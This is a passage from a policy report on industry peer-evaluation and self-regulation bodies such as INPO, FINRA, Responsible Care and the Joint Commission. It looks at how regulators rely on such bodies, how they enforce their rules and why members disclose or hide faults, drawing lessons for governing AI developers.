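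A peer evaluation body could supply some of the missing information by giving insurers a score for each developer. But an insurer would want to know whether developers with bad scores cause more losses, and nobody can check that until losses occur. NEIL at least had outages and equipment failures to compare with INPO's ratings.

### The power to expel a broker

US brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains that expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the whole securities industry. Utilities have much more choice, at least legally, because they could leave INPO and keep generating electricity.

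FINRA is a private non-profit body and is much larger than INPO. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion, about 15 times INPO's budget. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend on things like a firm's trading volume, income, staff and branches. The rest came from charges for particular services and from work for other regulators. FINRA has to file each new fee with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment.

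FINRA's board is also less dependent on members than INPO's. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article on proposals to copy FINRA for AI, notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. The article adds that critics still worry that public governors' own conflicts of interest can pull the board away from the public's priorities.

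In 2025, FINRA conducted 970 examinations of firms chosen by risk, about three for every ten members, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by something specific. FINRA's own staff conduct them, although people from member firms can help decide some disciplinary cases. The annual report and FINRA's *Key Statistics* give the most serious penalties that followed.

| | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended |
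|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in those six years and barred nearly 1,300 people. Expulsion is therefore mostly a threat, and individuals bear most of the severe punishment. Because FINRA has about 3,200 members, customers of an expelled firm can find another broker without trouble. A body with half a dozen AI developers as members would find it much harder to expel one, because each has a large share of the market.

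A regulator that keeps its fines has an incentive to impose more of them. FINRA ordered $74.2 million of fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It plans its operating budget on the assumption that there will be no fines, and it does not base staff pay on them. Its board can spend the money only on four kinds of purpose, including educating investors, training staff and improving its monitoring systems. FINRA does not appear to be pursuing more cases. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, whose analysis ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports, counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 2024, although the fines it counted rose from $59 million to $75 million.

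This power raises a constitutional question that INPO has largely avoided. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand government power to a private body without enough government supervision. FINRA answers that the SEC supervises it closely. The SEC can change or delete any FINRA rule, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has tested that answer for years. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA panel upheld much of this in March 2022. It ordered Alpine to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop charging the fees, and it imposed a permanent bar. Alpine sued that October. In April 2023, FINRA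 began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop charging the fees.

Alpine won one important point in November 2024, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA could not use its fast-track process to expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the court thought Alpine would probably succeed with its private nondelegation argument on this point, because an immediate expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had looked at the case. FINRA then changed its rules so that fast-track expulsions must wait for SEC review. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the rest of Alpine's case.

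The broader challenge then went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026), she held that the eighth, over the right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. Howell accepted that FINRA is private and that the SEC has final authority over it. Alpine's lawyer told Financial Planning that the firm would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

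Critics doubt that the SEC's supervision constrains FINRA much in practice. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC works from a record FINRA has compiled, which makes the review "symbolic at best". The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) cites the case of Frank Black, a broker. FINRA took four years to investigate him and his firm and impose penalties of more than $70,000. The SEC then took four years to decide his appeal, and two more years passed while FINRA reconsidered part of the case and the SEC ruled again. The Alliance, a campaign group, is supporting Black in court, but six years is a very long time for an appeal meant to keep a private body in check.

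In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a firm's owner who argued that FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges also raised doubts about punishing people without a jury. In July, the court declined to rehear the case. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that, as of October, a broker was asking the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own hearings.

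American courts expect a public official to be able to stop a private body before it puts a company out of business. INPO faces few legal challenges like Alpine's because it only gives opinions. An industry body therefore cannot have both FINRA's power and INPO's independence from government.

### The chemical industry's code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a useful test of what happens when an industry sets standards and does little to enforce them. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The motive for the program was the same as in nuclear power after Three Mile Island. At the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began requiring its members to commit to codes of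 practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. But members judged their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, only some of which had joined Responsible Care.

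King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others. Big plants release more than small ones, so they also compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. They then looked at whether members' plants improved faster than other companies' plants.

King and Lenox found no evidence that joining Responsible Care made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with relatively high emissions had also been more likely to join. The likely explanation is that a dirty company could gain respectability by joining without improving, since nobody would expose or expel it.

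The study relied on emissions data that the plants reported themselves. Companies also chose whether to join the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data do not capture. King and Lenox measured pollution, so their result does not show whether the programme prevented accidents, which were closer to the original worry after Bhopal. Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence against assuming that a shared reputation will make companies behave, because chemical companies had about as much reason to fear another Bhopal as utilities had to fear another Three Mile Island.

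The association, now the American Chemistry Council, tightened the programme in the 2000s. It required members, which had previously graded themselves in private, to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and it began publishing figures on members' performance. These auditors mainly check whether a company has a proper system for managing its risks, though, and a company with good procedures can still pollute a lot. King and Lenox's data end well before the change, so their result applies only to the earlier version, which had no penalties.

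Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, considered a similar certificate for how well AI developers protect their systems from theft and misuse. An outside assessor would audit each developer, a committee would review the result, and a public register would list those that passed. Developers that broke the rules could lose the certificate. Mitch and colleagues expected only medium-to-low compliance, because the main penalty for staying out would be a worse reputation. They also thought the industry would probably set softer standards to avoid putting companies off, though developers might take rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. These are judgements drawn from interviews and seven existing American schemes, but they fit what happened with Responsible Care.

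### Reactor companies that have not joined INPO

INPO has relied on peer pressure partly because every American nuclear utility is a member. New reactor companies may change that. The federal pilot programme for advanced reactors aimed to have reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026, but in April only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, was in INPO's supplier programme.

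None of the other eight refused outright when Camacho asked them. Oklo hoped to join, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated that they might. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they planned to join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Aalo gave the most specific reason. It was waiting to see how the NRC would oversee its kind of reactor, and said it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. That is reasonable for a company without a commercial plant, but it means nobody from INPO would check whether Aalo was following those practices.

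Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, gave Camacho a less flattering explanation. He said start-ups are trying to make money and will question anything that does not contribute directly to profit. Established utilities have seen INPO's work reduce their shutdowns, but a start-up without an operating reactor has no shutdowns to reduce, so it may see INPO as more red tape.

Jeff Place of INPO replied that the whole industry is at risk if the nuclear community does not come together. He also said INPO was already dealing with most of the leading companies. Its supplier programme had 11 members, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. It has invited newcomers onto a committee that helps decide what support they should get. Some newcomers want to run their own plants and are asking INPO for help with training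 operators, which utilities have traditionally done.

The supplier programme is for companies that design and sell reactors, and joining it is a smaller step than submitting an operating plant to evaluation. A start-up outside the programme could still become a full member of INPO before it sells any electricity. It would be more worrying if one of these companies started up a reactor without joining INPO and had an accident. Utilities that had submitted to INPO's evaluations for decades would then probably share the blame.

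INPO cannot make anyone join. Camacho suggests that other parties, such as insurers, may push the start-ups towards INPO as the companies move from designing reactors to building them. An insurer that wants to know how a plant compares with INPO's practices will be harder to ignore than an invitation from INPO at the design stage.

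## How regulators use, credit or reject a peer body's findings

A regulator that works alongside a peer body must decide how much to rely on it, because the government still answers to the public for the result. At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings had much more effect after the NRC intervened.

### From ignoring a peer body to delegating to it

The table lists a regulator's options in rising order of reliance.

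| What the regulator does | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the findings | The NRC's licensing of the Seabrook plant in 1990, according to a House subcommittee | Officials overlook faults that somebody has already found |
| Reads them | NRC inspectors based at each plant, from August 1990 | Officials know about a fault but leave it to the private body |
| Drops duplicate inspections | The NRC's special inspections of plant management, from 1982 | Fewer public inspectors see the plant |
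| Treats a pass as compliance | Medicare's acceptance of accredited hospitals | The private body's mistakes become the government's |
| Delegates the task | FINRA's policing of brokers, under the SEC | The government loses the skill to check the work |

A regulator can rely on a peer body more for some tasks than for others. The NRC reads INPO's evaluations of how a plant is run but does its own inspections, while for plant staff training it relies heavily on INPO. The more a government relies on a private body, the more it needs to check that body's work, because fewer public inspectors are there to notice mistakes.

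There is a reasonable case for regulators ignoring a peer body's findings altogether. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argued that its staff did not need to review every document from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because utilities must report serious violations and safety defects to the NRC whether or not INPO notices them. The NRC was responding to a House subcommittee's complaint that it had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant's safety.

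Citizens' groups had meanwhile obtained INPO's reports on Seabrook. A coalition that wanted to close another reactor, Nine Mile One in New York, wrote to Senator D'Amato that the reports listed problems in crucial safety systems that the NRC's licensing process had never addressed. The letter, which D'Amato (1990) forwarded to the NRC, also complained that INPO was operating "in lieu of the NRC" and out of public view. The coalition was not neutral, but it had a point about the licence, because the NRC could not know whether the reports contained anything new if it had not read them.

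In August 1990, the NRC decided it would be prudent to read INPO's reports. According to GAO, its new instructions told the senior inspector at each plant to compare INPO's results with the NRC's own and check that the utility had reported every significant safety problem. If a report raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector could ask the utility what it had done about it, with the agreement of the head of the NRC's regional office. Otherwise, NRC staff would not normally track INPO's findings or the utility's response.

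### The memorandum between the NRC and INPO

The NRC and INPO set out their relationship in a memorandum, which they revise every few years. The current one dates from 1 December 2022, according to the NRC's notice for a meeting about training, *The annual meeting between the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute* (2026). Earlier versions include those of 1988, 2007 and September 2013. Some revisions were trivial. The 2010 one only changed the name of an INPO product (Andersen, 2010, *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*). The main terms changed little between 1988 and 2007, so the 2007 version is probably a fair guide to the present arrangement, though individual clauses may have changed since.

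The memorandum does not bind either side. Under the 2007 version, words such as "shall" and "will" create no contract, and the NRC can depart from the terms whenever its duties require, though it promises to warn INPO first if practical. Congress gave the NRC those duties, and the NRC could not sensibly bargain them away to an industry body. INPO therefore has no legal means of holding the NRC to its promises, including the promise to leave most findings alone.

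INPO expects utilities to let NRC inspectors and managers read its evaluation reports at the plant. NRC managers can also read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta to get a general picture of how the evaluations are going. The NRC promises its best efforts to keep INPO's documents from the public, because INPO holds that utilities would be less open if the documents were released.

The NRC can also ask to send an observer with an INPO team, and both sides expected this to happen several times a year. This lets the NRC judge the evaluators as well as the plant. Staff from the NRC's regional offices do not normally observe evaluations in their own region, presumably so that inspectors don't bring private knowledge from INPO's visit back to their work regulating the plant. But the utility has to agree to the observer. A company that expected a bad evaluation could refuse, which would keep the NRC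 from observing the visits that matter most.

The most important clause limits when the NRC pursues an INPO finding itself. Because INPO has its own way of getting members to correct faults, the NRC does so only when the finding concerns a significant safety problem and the NRC has no other reasonable way to meet its legal responsibilities. Under the slightly looser 1988 version, the NRC would "primarily" pursue "potentially significant" problems. The 2007 version drops "primarily" and "potentially".

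If an INPO team finds that supervisors tolerate careless testing, the NRC would normally leave that to INPO. If the team finds that an emergency pump would not start, the utility will probably have to report the pump to the NRC anyway, and the NRC can act on that report without using INPO's. The clause matters mainly for problems that fall between these two, such as a slow decline in management that has not yet broken a rule, as happened for years at Peach Bottom.

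The NRC's enforcement policy is generally more lenient towards violations that companies find and fix on their own, and it treats a violation that a utility discovers because of an INPO evaluation as one the utility found itself. Without this provision, inviting INPO in would carry a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer might advise the plant to show the evaluators as little as possible.

The NRC also says it intends to recognise INPO's evaluations and minimise its own inspections where they would duplicate INPO's, provided that INPO's programme keeps succeeding and the NRC can review it effectively. The two organisations try to avoid arriving at a plant at the same time, and the NRC shares its inspection schedules twice a year.

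The NRC and INPO meet only to exchange information. The NRC may not use the meetings to get INPO's advice on policy, and it publishes the minutes. These limits are partly a legal precaution, because a federal law on advisory committees imposes extra rules on outside groups that officials consult. They also make it harder for the industry to shape regulation in private through INPO, which inspects its plants.

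### What congressional auditors found in 1991

Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO went through the NRC's files of INPO documents and interviewed officials at both organisations. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of inspecting plants itself. NRC staff said they would use INPO's reports in "rare instances", but could not name an occasion when they had used one in their oversight.

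GAO was checking whether the NRC relied too much on INPO. NRC staff said their inspectors already knew about the significant problems in INPO's reports, which eased that concern. If that was so, however, the NRC may have learned little from the reports and read them mostly to check that its inspectors had not missed anything.

GAO found that the NRC had cut one kind of inspection because of INPO. The NRC's Performance Appraisal Teams examined how well a plant's managers controlled operations, maintenance, training and design changes. They inspected three plants in fiscal year 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. Then INPO began its own evaluations, which impressed the NRC's teams, and in 1982 the NRC cut its team inspections to about three to six a year.

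The NRC's decision to make fewer appraisal inspections was reasonable, since two teams were asking the same managers much the same questions. But the inspections had also let the NRC judge how effective INPO was, so the change reduced its ability to check the body it was starting to rely on.

The NRC soon dropped these inspections altogether, for a different reason. Inspecting management controls had not revealed how extensively equipment could fail at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An appraisal team visited the plant in the summer of 1984, and the following year equipment failures and operators' errors disabled the system that feeds water to the steam generators. The NRC had recommended a third auxiliary pump in 1979 to correct a design weakness, but it had allowed the utility time to study alternatives.

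The NRC replaced the appraisal teams with inspections that follow one safety system in depth, from its design to its testing. If inspectors find a fault in the hardware, they look for the management failure behind it. INPO tends to start instead from small lapses by staff and infer weak supervision. If a regulator dropped its hardware inspections because a peer body was good at evaluating management, the peer body might not replace them.

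GAO's main criticism concerned warnings to the industry. When a fault at one plant could occur elsewhere, the NRC could send all operators a public information notice. INPO sent its members similar warnings but kept them private. Under the 1988 memorandum, the NRC agreed to make reasonable efforts to check whether INPO's warning made an NRC notice unnecessary.

In about 12 cases over two years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a warning from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer body, made its own notice unnecessary. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year in that period, so it dropped roughly one in 16 of those it would otherwise have issued. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly. A valve with the wrong setting can leak badly enough to disable the safety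 system it is attached to. INPO sent out its own warning before the NRC's notice was finished, and the NRC dropped the notice.

Every operator got the warning, so the decision probably did little harm to safety. The public could still read each utility's report of what had gone wrong at its own plant, but it could not tell that the NRC thought the same thing might happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the subject.

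Under the 2007 memorandum, the NRC cannot decide against a public warning solely because INPO has dealt with the issue, but it can take INPO's warning into account. This partly matches GAO's rule, which would have been easier for outsiders to check because they cannot easily tell how much weight the NRC gave a private warning when it decided not to issue a public one.

### Training accreditation and the court case that changed it

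The NRC relies on INPO most in the training of plant staff. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other suitable guidance on training. INPO was then building a programme to accredit utilities' training courses. In 1985, the NRC endorsed that programme in a policy statement and put off any new rules. It kept to this approach in 1988.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC, which argued that its policy statement counted as guidance. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, holding that Congress had asked for requirements and that a utility could ignore a policy statement without breaking any law. The NRC could still use INPO's work after the ruling, but the duty to train staff properly had to come from the government in an enforceable form.

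In 1993 the NRC issued a binding rule that requires each plant to use a "systems approach to training" for nine groups of staff, including shift supervisors, maintenance technicians and engineers. The plant must analyse what a job involves, derive learning objectives from that analysis, design the course around them and test whether trainees have mastered them. It must then watch how trainees perform at work and revise the course if, for example, technicians who passed a course on valves keep reassembling them wrongly.

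The rule left INPO's accreditation largely intact. The NRC expected INPO-accredited programmes to meet the new requirements already, so most utilities had little to change. The 2007 memorandum describes accreditation as "a means but not a requirement" for complying with the rule. A utility could in theory design its training without INPO and defend it to the NRC, but accreditation is the normal route and comes close to deemed status.

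To get a training programme accredited, a utility first evaluates it with help from INPO. A team of INPO and utility staff then visits, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to award, renew, delay or withdraw accreditation, or put the programme on probation. The NRC nominates some of the board's voting members, who cannot be NRC employees. NRC staff can watch the board's meetings but not its private deliberations. If the board puts a programme on probation, the NRC lets the utility fix the weaknesses under INPO's supervision.

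The NRC's direct view of this process is fairly limited. *Summary of the 2018 Annual United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission/Institute of Nuclear* (Salgado, 2018) records that INPO made 28 accreditation visits between May 2017 and April 2018. An NRC observer joined one, the minimum under the 2007 memorandum. NRC observers had attended all of the board's sessions, but the two sides discussed whether that was too many, and INPO was happy for the NRC to attend every other one. INPO was also lengthening the accreditation cycle from four years to six, while adding quarterly assessments and an evaluation every two years.

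At the same meeting, INPO asked the NRC to resume its annual report on training effectiveness, because INPO learned from the report how well the accrediting board was working. INPO may also have wanted the government's endorsement, but it had a practical reason to ask, since it cannot easily tell from its own records whether its standards have slipped.

The strongest check on INPO's accreditation is the NRC's own licensing examination, which everyone must pass before operating a reactor's controls. If INPO accredited poor courses for operators, more candidates should fail. By May 2018, the NRC had given 22 of these examinations under new standards, and Salgado reported that pass rates were rising. The NRC was short of money and examiners, which made it harder to offer utilities the dates they wanted. The examinations cover only operators and their supervisors, not the technicians and engineers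 whose training the 1993 rule also covers.

A government could divide the work on AI similarly, letting an industry body review how a developer manages safety while the government tests the finished model.

Accreditation has also made the requirements harder for the public to see. INPO's guidelines for training licensed operators are confidential. In 2018, members of the public were asking the NRC which classes they needed to take to become operators, and the NRC had to ask INPO whether it could release parts of the guidelines. INPO said it would review the request. The NRC had tried to avoid this problem. Under the 2007 memorandum, it does not normally cite INPO's training documents as a way of meeting its requirements, because that might turn private guidelines into law. But people outside the industry still need to read a private guideline that nearly everyone follows, even if the government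 hasn't cited it.

Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC has "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO on training. This seems about right as a description of who examines the courses day to day, but it overstates the legal arrangement, because the NRC wrote the rule and can enforce it.

### The 2026 case for fewer inspections

In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began planning to inspect plants less. The White House had directed it to shift resources from oversight to licensing, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050. Ho Nieh has defended the cuts on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture.

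The NRC does not formally use INPO's ratings to decide how much to inspect a plant. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a minimum programme for every reactor. The NRC inspects a plant further if its own inspectors find problems, if its analysis of an event reveals a weakness, or if the plant's performance figures cross a threshold. Under the policy, staff who propose new inspections should normally offset them with cuts elsewhere.

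The argument for fewer inspections has some merit. American plants run much better than they did in the 1980s, inspectors may find little at the best of them, and the NRC needs experienced people to review new reactor designs. If INPO already examines how a plant is run more deeply than the NRC does, NRC inspections of the same things are probably the least harmful to cut.

Outsiders can't easily check the evidence about safety culture, because much of it is in INPO's confidential reports. INPO has also cut back its own visits. If each organisation does less because it trusts the other, a plant in slow decline could go longer without a close inspection. The NRC would have better grounds for relying on INPO if it first re-inspected a sample of plants that INPO had just evaluated and published what INPO missed. The 2007 memorandum provides for observers but not for such a comparison.

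### Deemed status in American hospitals

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, does make such a comparison. A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. The hospital can ask a state agency to inspect it on the federal government's behalf or pay a private accreditor to do so. If it passes the accreditor's inspection, Medicare treats it as meeting the conditions, which is called deemed status. Most American hospitals get this status through the Joint Commission, a non-profit that has inspected hospitals since the 1950s.

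The Joint Commission employs its own inspectors, mostly experienced clinicians and administrators, and does not generally borrow staff from one hospital to inspect another, so it is not quite a peer evaluation body. But hospitals pay for it, and hospital and medical associations have long had seats on its board. It therefore has the same reason as INPO to avoid offending those it inspects, and the government relies on it much more than on INPO.

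Congress wrote the Joint Commission's status into the original Medicare law in 1965 but did not provide for validation surveys to check its results until 1972. In a validation survey, a state agency re-inspects a hospital that the accreditor has just passed, traditionally within 60 days. Officials then compare the serious faults that each inspection found. A fault that only the state found counts as a miss by the accreditor if officials judge that it probably existed at the time of the accreditor's visit. The hospital also loses its deemed status, and the state agency supervises it until it fixes the problem.

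In 2004, GAO examined state agencies' re-inspections of a sample of 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. The agencies had carried out these surveys between 2000 and 2002 and found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had failed to identify serious deficiencies at 123 of those 157 hospitals, or 78%. It had missed about 69% of the individual serious deficiencies.

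Medicare's own measure makes the same results look much better. It divides the number of hospitals with missed deficiencies by the number in the whole sample, including those with nothing to find, which gives a miss rate of 123 out of 500, or about 25%. Both figures are correct, but 78% is the better measure of the inspectors' skill. If 10 hospitals in 100 had serious deficiencies and the accreditor missed them all, Medicare's measure would still be only 10%.

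In the Joint Commission's defence, the state agencies checked about 11,000 requirements across the 500 hospitals and found deficiencies in only about 2% of them. The comparison also treats the state's list as correct, so the Joint Commission gets no credit for any faults it found that state inspectors missed. And GAO was judging an inspection process that the Joint Commission replaced in 2004. Even so, the Joint Commission had about a one in five chance of identifying a hospital with a serious fault as seriously deficient, which is very poor for an inspection that the government accepts in place of its own.

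At the time, Medicare officials could do little about this, because the Joint Commission's status came directly from Congress. GAO recommended giving them the same power over the Joint Commission's hospital programme that they had over other accreditors. Congress did so in 2008, and since 2010 the Joint Commission has had to apply to the Medicare agency for approval, as its competitors do. A miss rate of 20% or more on Medicare's measure can trigger a review of an accreditor's programme.

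In the mid-2010s, the Medicare agency reported miss rates of roughly 40% for hospital accreditors, compared with 25% on the same measure in GAO's sample. The later samples were smaller, so the figures do not prove that accreditors got worse, and they are now about a decade old. But the rates were about twice the level that can trigger a review, and the Joint Commission kept its approval.

This is probably because withdrawing approval from the Joint Commission would be so disruptive. State agencies would have to inspect thousands of hospitals that they had left to the Commission for decades, and they do not have the staff. A regulator that has given up its own inspectors can threaten to drop a private body, but the body knows the threat would be hard to carry out.

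As another remedy, Medicare officials began a pilot in 2018 in which government inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and watch it work, much as NRC observers do with INPO. This avoids arguments about whether a fault appeared after the first visit, but the accreditor knows it is being watched and may be unusually thorough. In 2024, officials also proposed limits on accreditors selling consulting services to the hospitals they inspect.

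Missed deficiencies matter less if they do not affect patients. In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Lam and colleagues compared patients at about 3,300 accredited hospitals with patients at about 1,100 hospitals that state agencies had inspected. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Death rates after the operations they studied were the same. A slightly smaller share of medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days.

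Hospitals choose who inspects them, so the two groups may differ in ways the study could not adjust for. Still, the results suggest that Medicare patients do about equally well under private and government inspection. That supports deemed status as a way to save public money more than it supports the idea that private inspectors hold hospitals to a higher standard.

### What the oil industry built after Deepwater Horizon

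On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The government then suspended deepwater drilling for every company. This gave the industry the same motive to watch its members that nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island.

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. In January 2011, it recommended that the oil and gas industry create a private safety institute, with INPO as its main model. The institute would set demanding standards, inspect companies against them and hold their executives to account. The commission wanted the institute in addition to a stronger government regulator. It also recognised that oil companies compete more directly than utilities did and have more technical secrets to protect from one another.

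The commission firmly opposed letting the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, run the institute. The association lobbied for oil companies and had a record of opposing tougher safety rules, which the commission thought made it unfit to police those companies.

The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute later in 2011. The Center collects and shares safety data and promotes good practice. Outside audit firms check whether each member has a proper system for managing safety, while INPO's teams look more at how people work. The Center also has no close equivalent of INPO's meetings of chief executives.

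A federal rule of October 2010 made safety management systems compulsory by turning a set of voluntary practices written by the American Petroleum Institute into legal requirements. A 2013 revision required an accredited outside auditor to lead each company's audit, and the Center took on the job of accrediting auditors. Companies must send the audit report and a plan for correcting any faults to the federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

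The regulator therefore gets more from these audits than the NRC gets from INPO, because it can keep the reports and act on them. It does not treat a good audit as proof of compliance and still sends its own inspectors offshore. But a company that knows the regulator will read the report has less reason to tell the auditor about a weakness, so the audits probably reveal less than an INPO evaluation would.

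No spill in American waters since Macondo has been as large. Blowouts of that size are so rare that this would be likely even if the new system had achieved very little.

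## Why members disclose faults and when they hide them

A visiting team sees only a sample of what goes on at a plant or a company, so it relies on the staff to disclose faults it would not find alone. But disclosing a fault can hurt the company, and a company that stays silent often won't be caught.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a member finds a fault that nobody outside the company knows about. If it tells the evaluators, it has to fix the fault and accept the delay, at a cost of r. The report may also leak, with probability ℓ, which would cost the company F through lost customers, lawsuits or a regulatory investigation. Reporting therefore costs r + ℓF on average.

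A company that hides the fault and does nothing about it saves the repair bill but takes two risks. Somebody may discover the concealment, with probability q, and then the company pays a penalty P. The fault may also cause an accident, with probability a, in which the company loses L. Hiding costs qP + aL on average, so the company gains by reporting when:

r + ℓF < qP + aL

In an example with invented figures, repair and delay cost $20 million, and reporting a fault carries a 10% chance of a leak that would cost $200 million. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $40 million. Hiding the fault carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion, plus a $100 million penalty if the concealment is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost of hiding is $15 million ($10 million from the accident and $5 million from the penalty), so the company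 keeps quiet. If the chance of discovery is 40%, the expected cost of hiding rises to $50 million, and the company reports.

With these figures, reporting starts to pay once the chance of discovery passes 30%. The table shows how that threshold moves.

| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | 30% |
| Repair and delay cost half as much | $30m | 20% |
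| An accident is twice as likely | $40m | 20% |
| The penalty doubles | $40m | 15% |
| Reports never leak | $20m | 10% |
| Reports never leak and the penalty doubles | $20m | 5% |

Perfect secrecy helps more than any other single change here, but when the chance of discovery is only 5%, the company still has a reason to hide the fault, because reporting it would cost $20 million and hiding it would cost $15 million. A peer evaluation body that promises confidentiality therefore also needs evaluators who can find faults without the company's help.

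L includes only the company's own loss. If the accident would also cost everyone else $10 billion, a 1% chance of it costs them $100 million on average, and the company has no financial reason to count that. The company also has to guess a. An engineer who puts the chance of an accident at one in ten thousand will value the risk at $100,000, and a company that wants to avoid a repair will be inclined to accept that estimate.

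The model leaves out a third choice, fixing the fault and telling nobody. In the example, that costs $20 million plus whatever penalty the company risks for its silence, so it can easily be cheaper than reporting. The fix protects the company's own customers and neighbours, but other members with the same fault don't learn about it.

The calculation also leaves out professional norms. Many engineers report faults because they think it is part of the job, and they would do so even if the calculation favored hiding them. But a manager usually decides whether to disclose, and that manager has to meet this year's budget and may have changed jobs before any accident happens.

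Staff who speak out make discovery more likely, and a company has limited control over them. If 20 people know about a fault and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. That would be just enough to make reporting the fault worthwhile for the company in the original example. But staff don't decide independently. They watch what happens to the first colleague who complains, so a company that punishes that person may silence the rest.

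A company also cannot report faults it has not found. If finding a fault creates a duty to fix it, a manager may prefer not to search thoroughly.

### Keeping reports from the public

INPO reduces the chance of a leak by keeping its evaluations private. Much of what it learns comes from talking to plant employees, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) describes INPO reports as compiled from their candid comments. The NRC can also read the evaluations, which created a legal problem because the Freedom of Information Act lets Americans demand documents from federal agencies.

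In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, asked the NRC for a set of INPO's reports on building and running nuclear plants. The NRC refused under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential business information. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes the eight years of litigation that followed. A trial court ruled for the NRC twice, and a three-judge appeals panel disagreed each time. In August 1992, the full appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four.

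Under the older test, an agency could withhold a document if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information or would harm the company's competitive position. The court kept that test for information a company has to supply. It made a simpler rule for information a company gives voluntarily, which the agency can withhold if the company would not normally release it to the public. INPO had given its reports to the NRC voluntarily, so they qualified.

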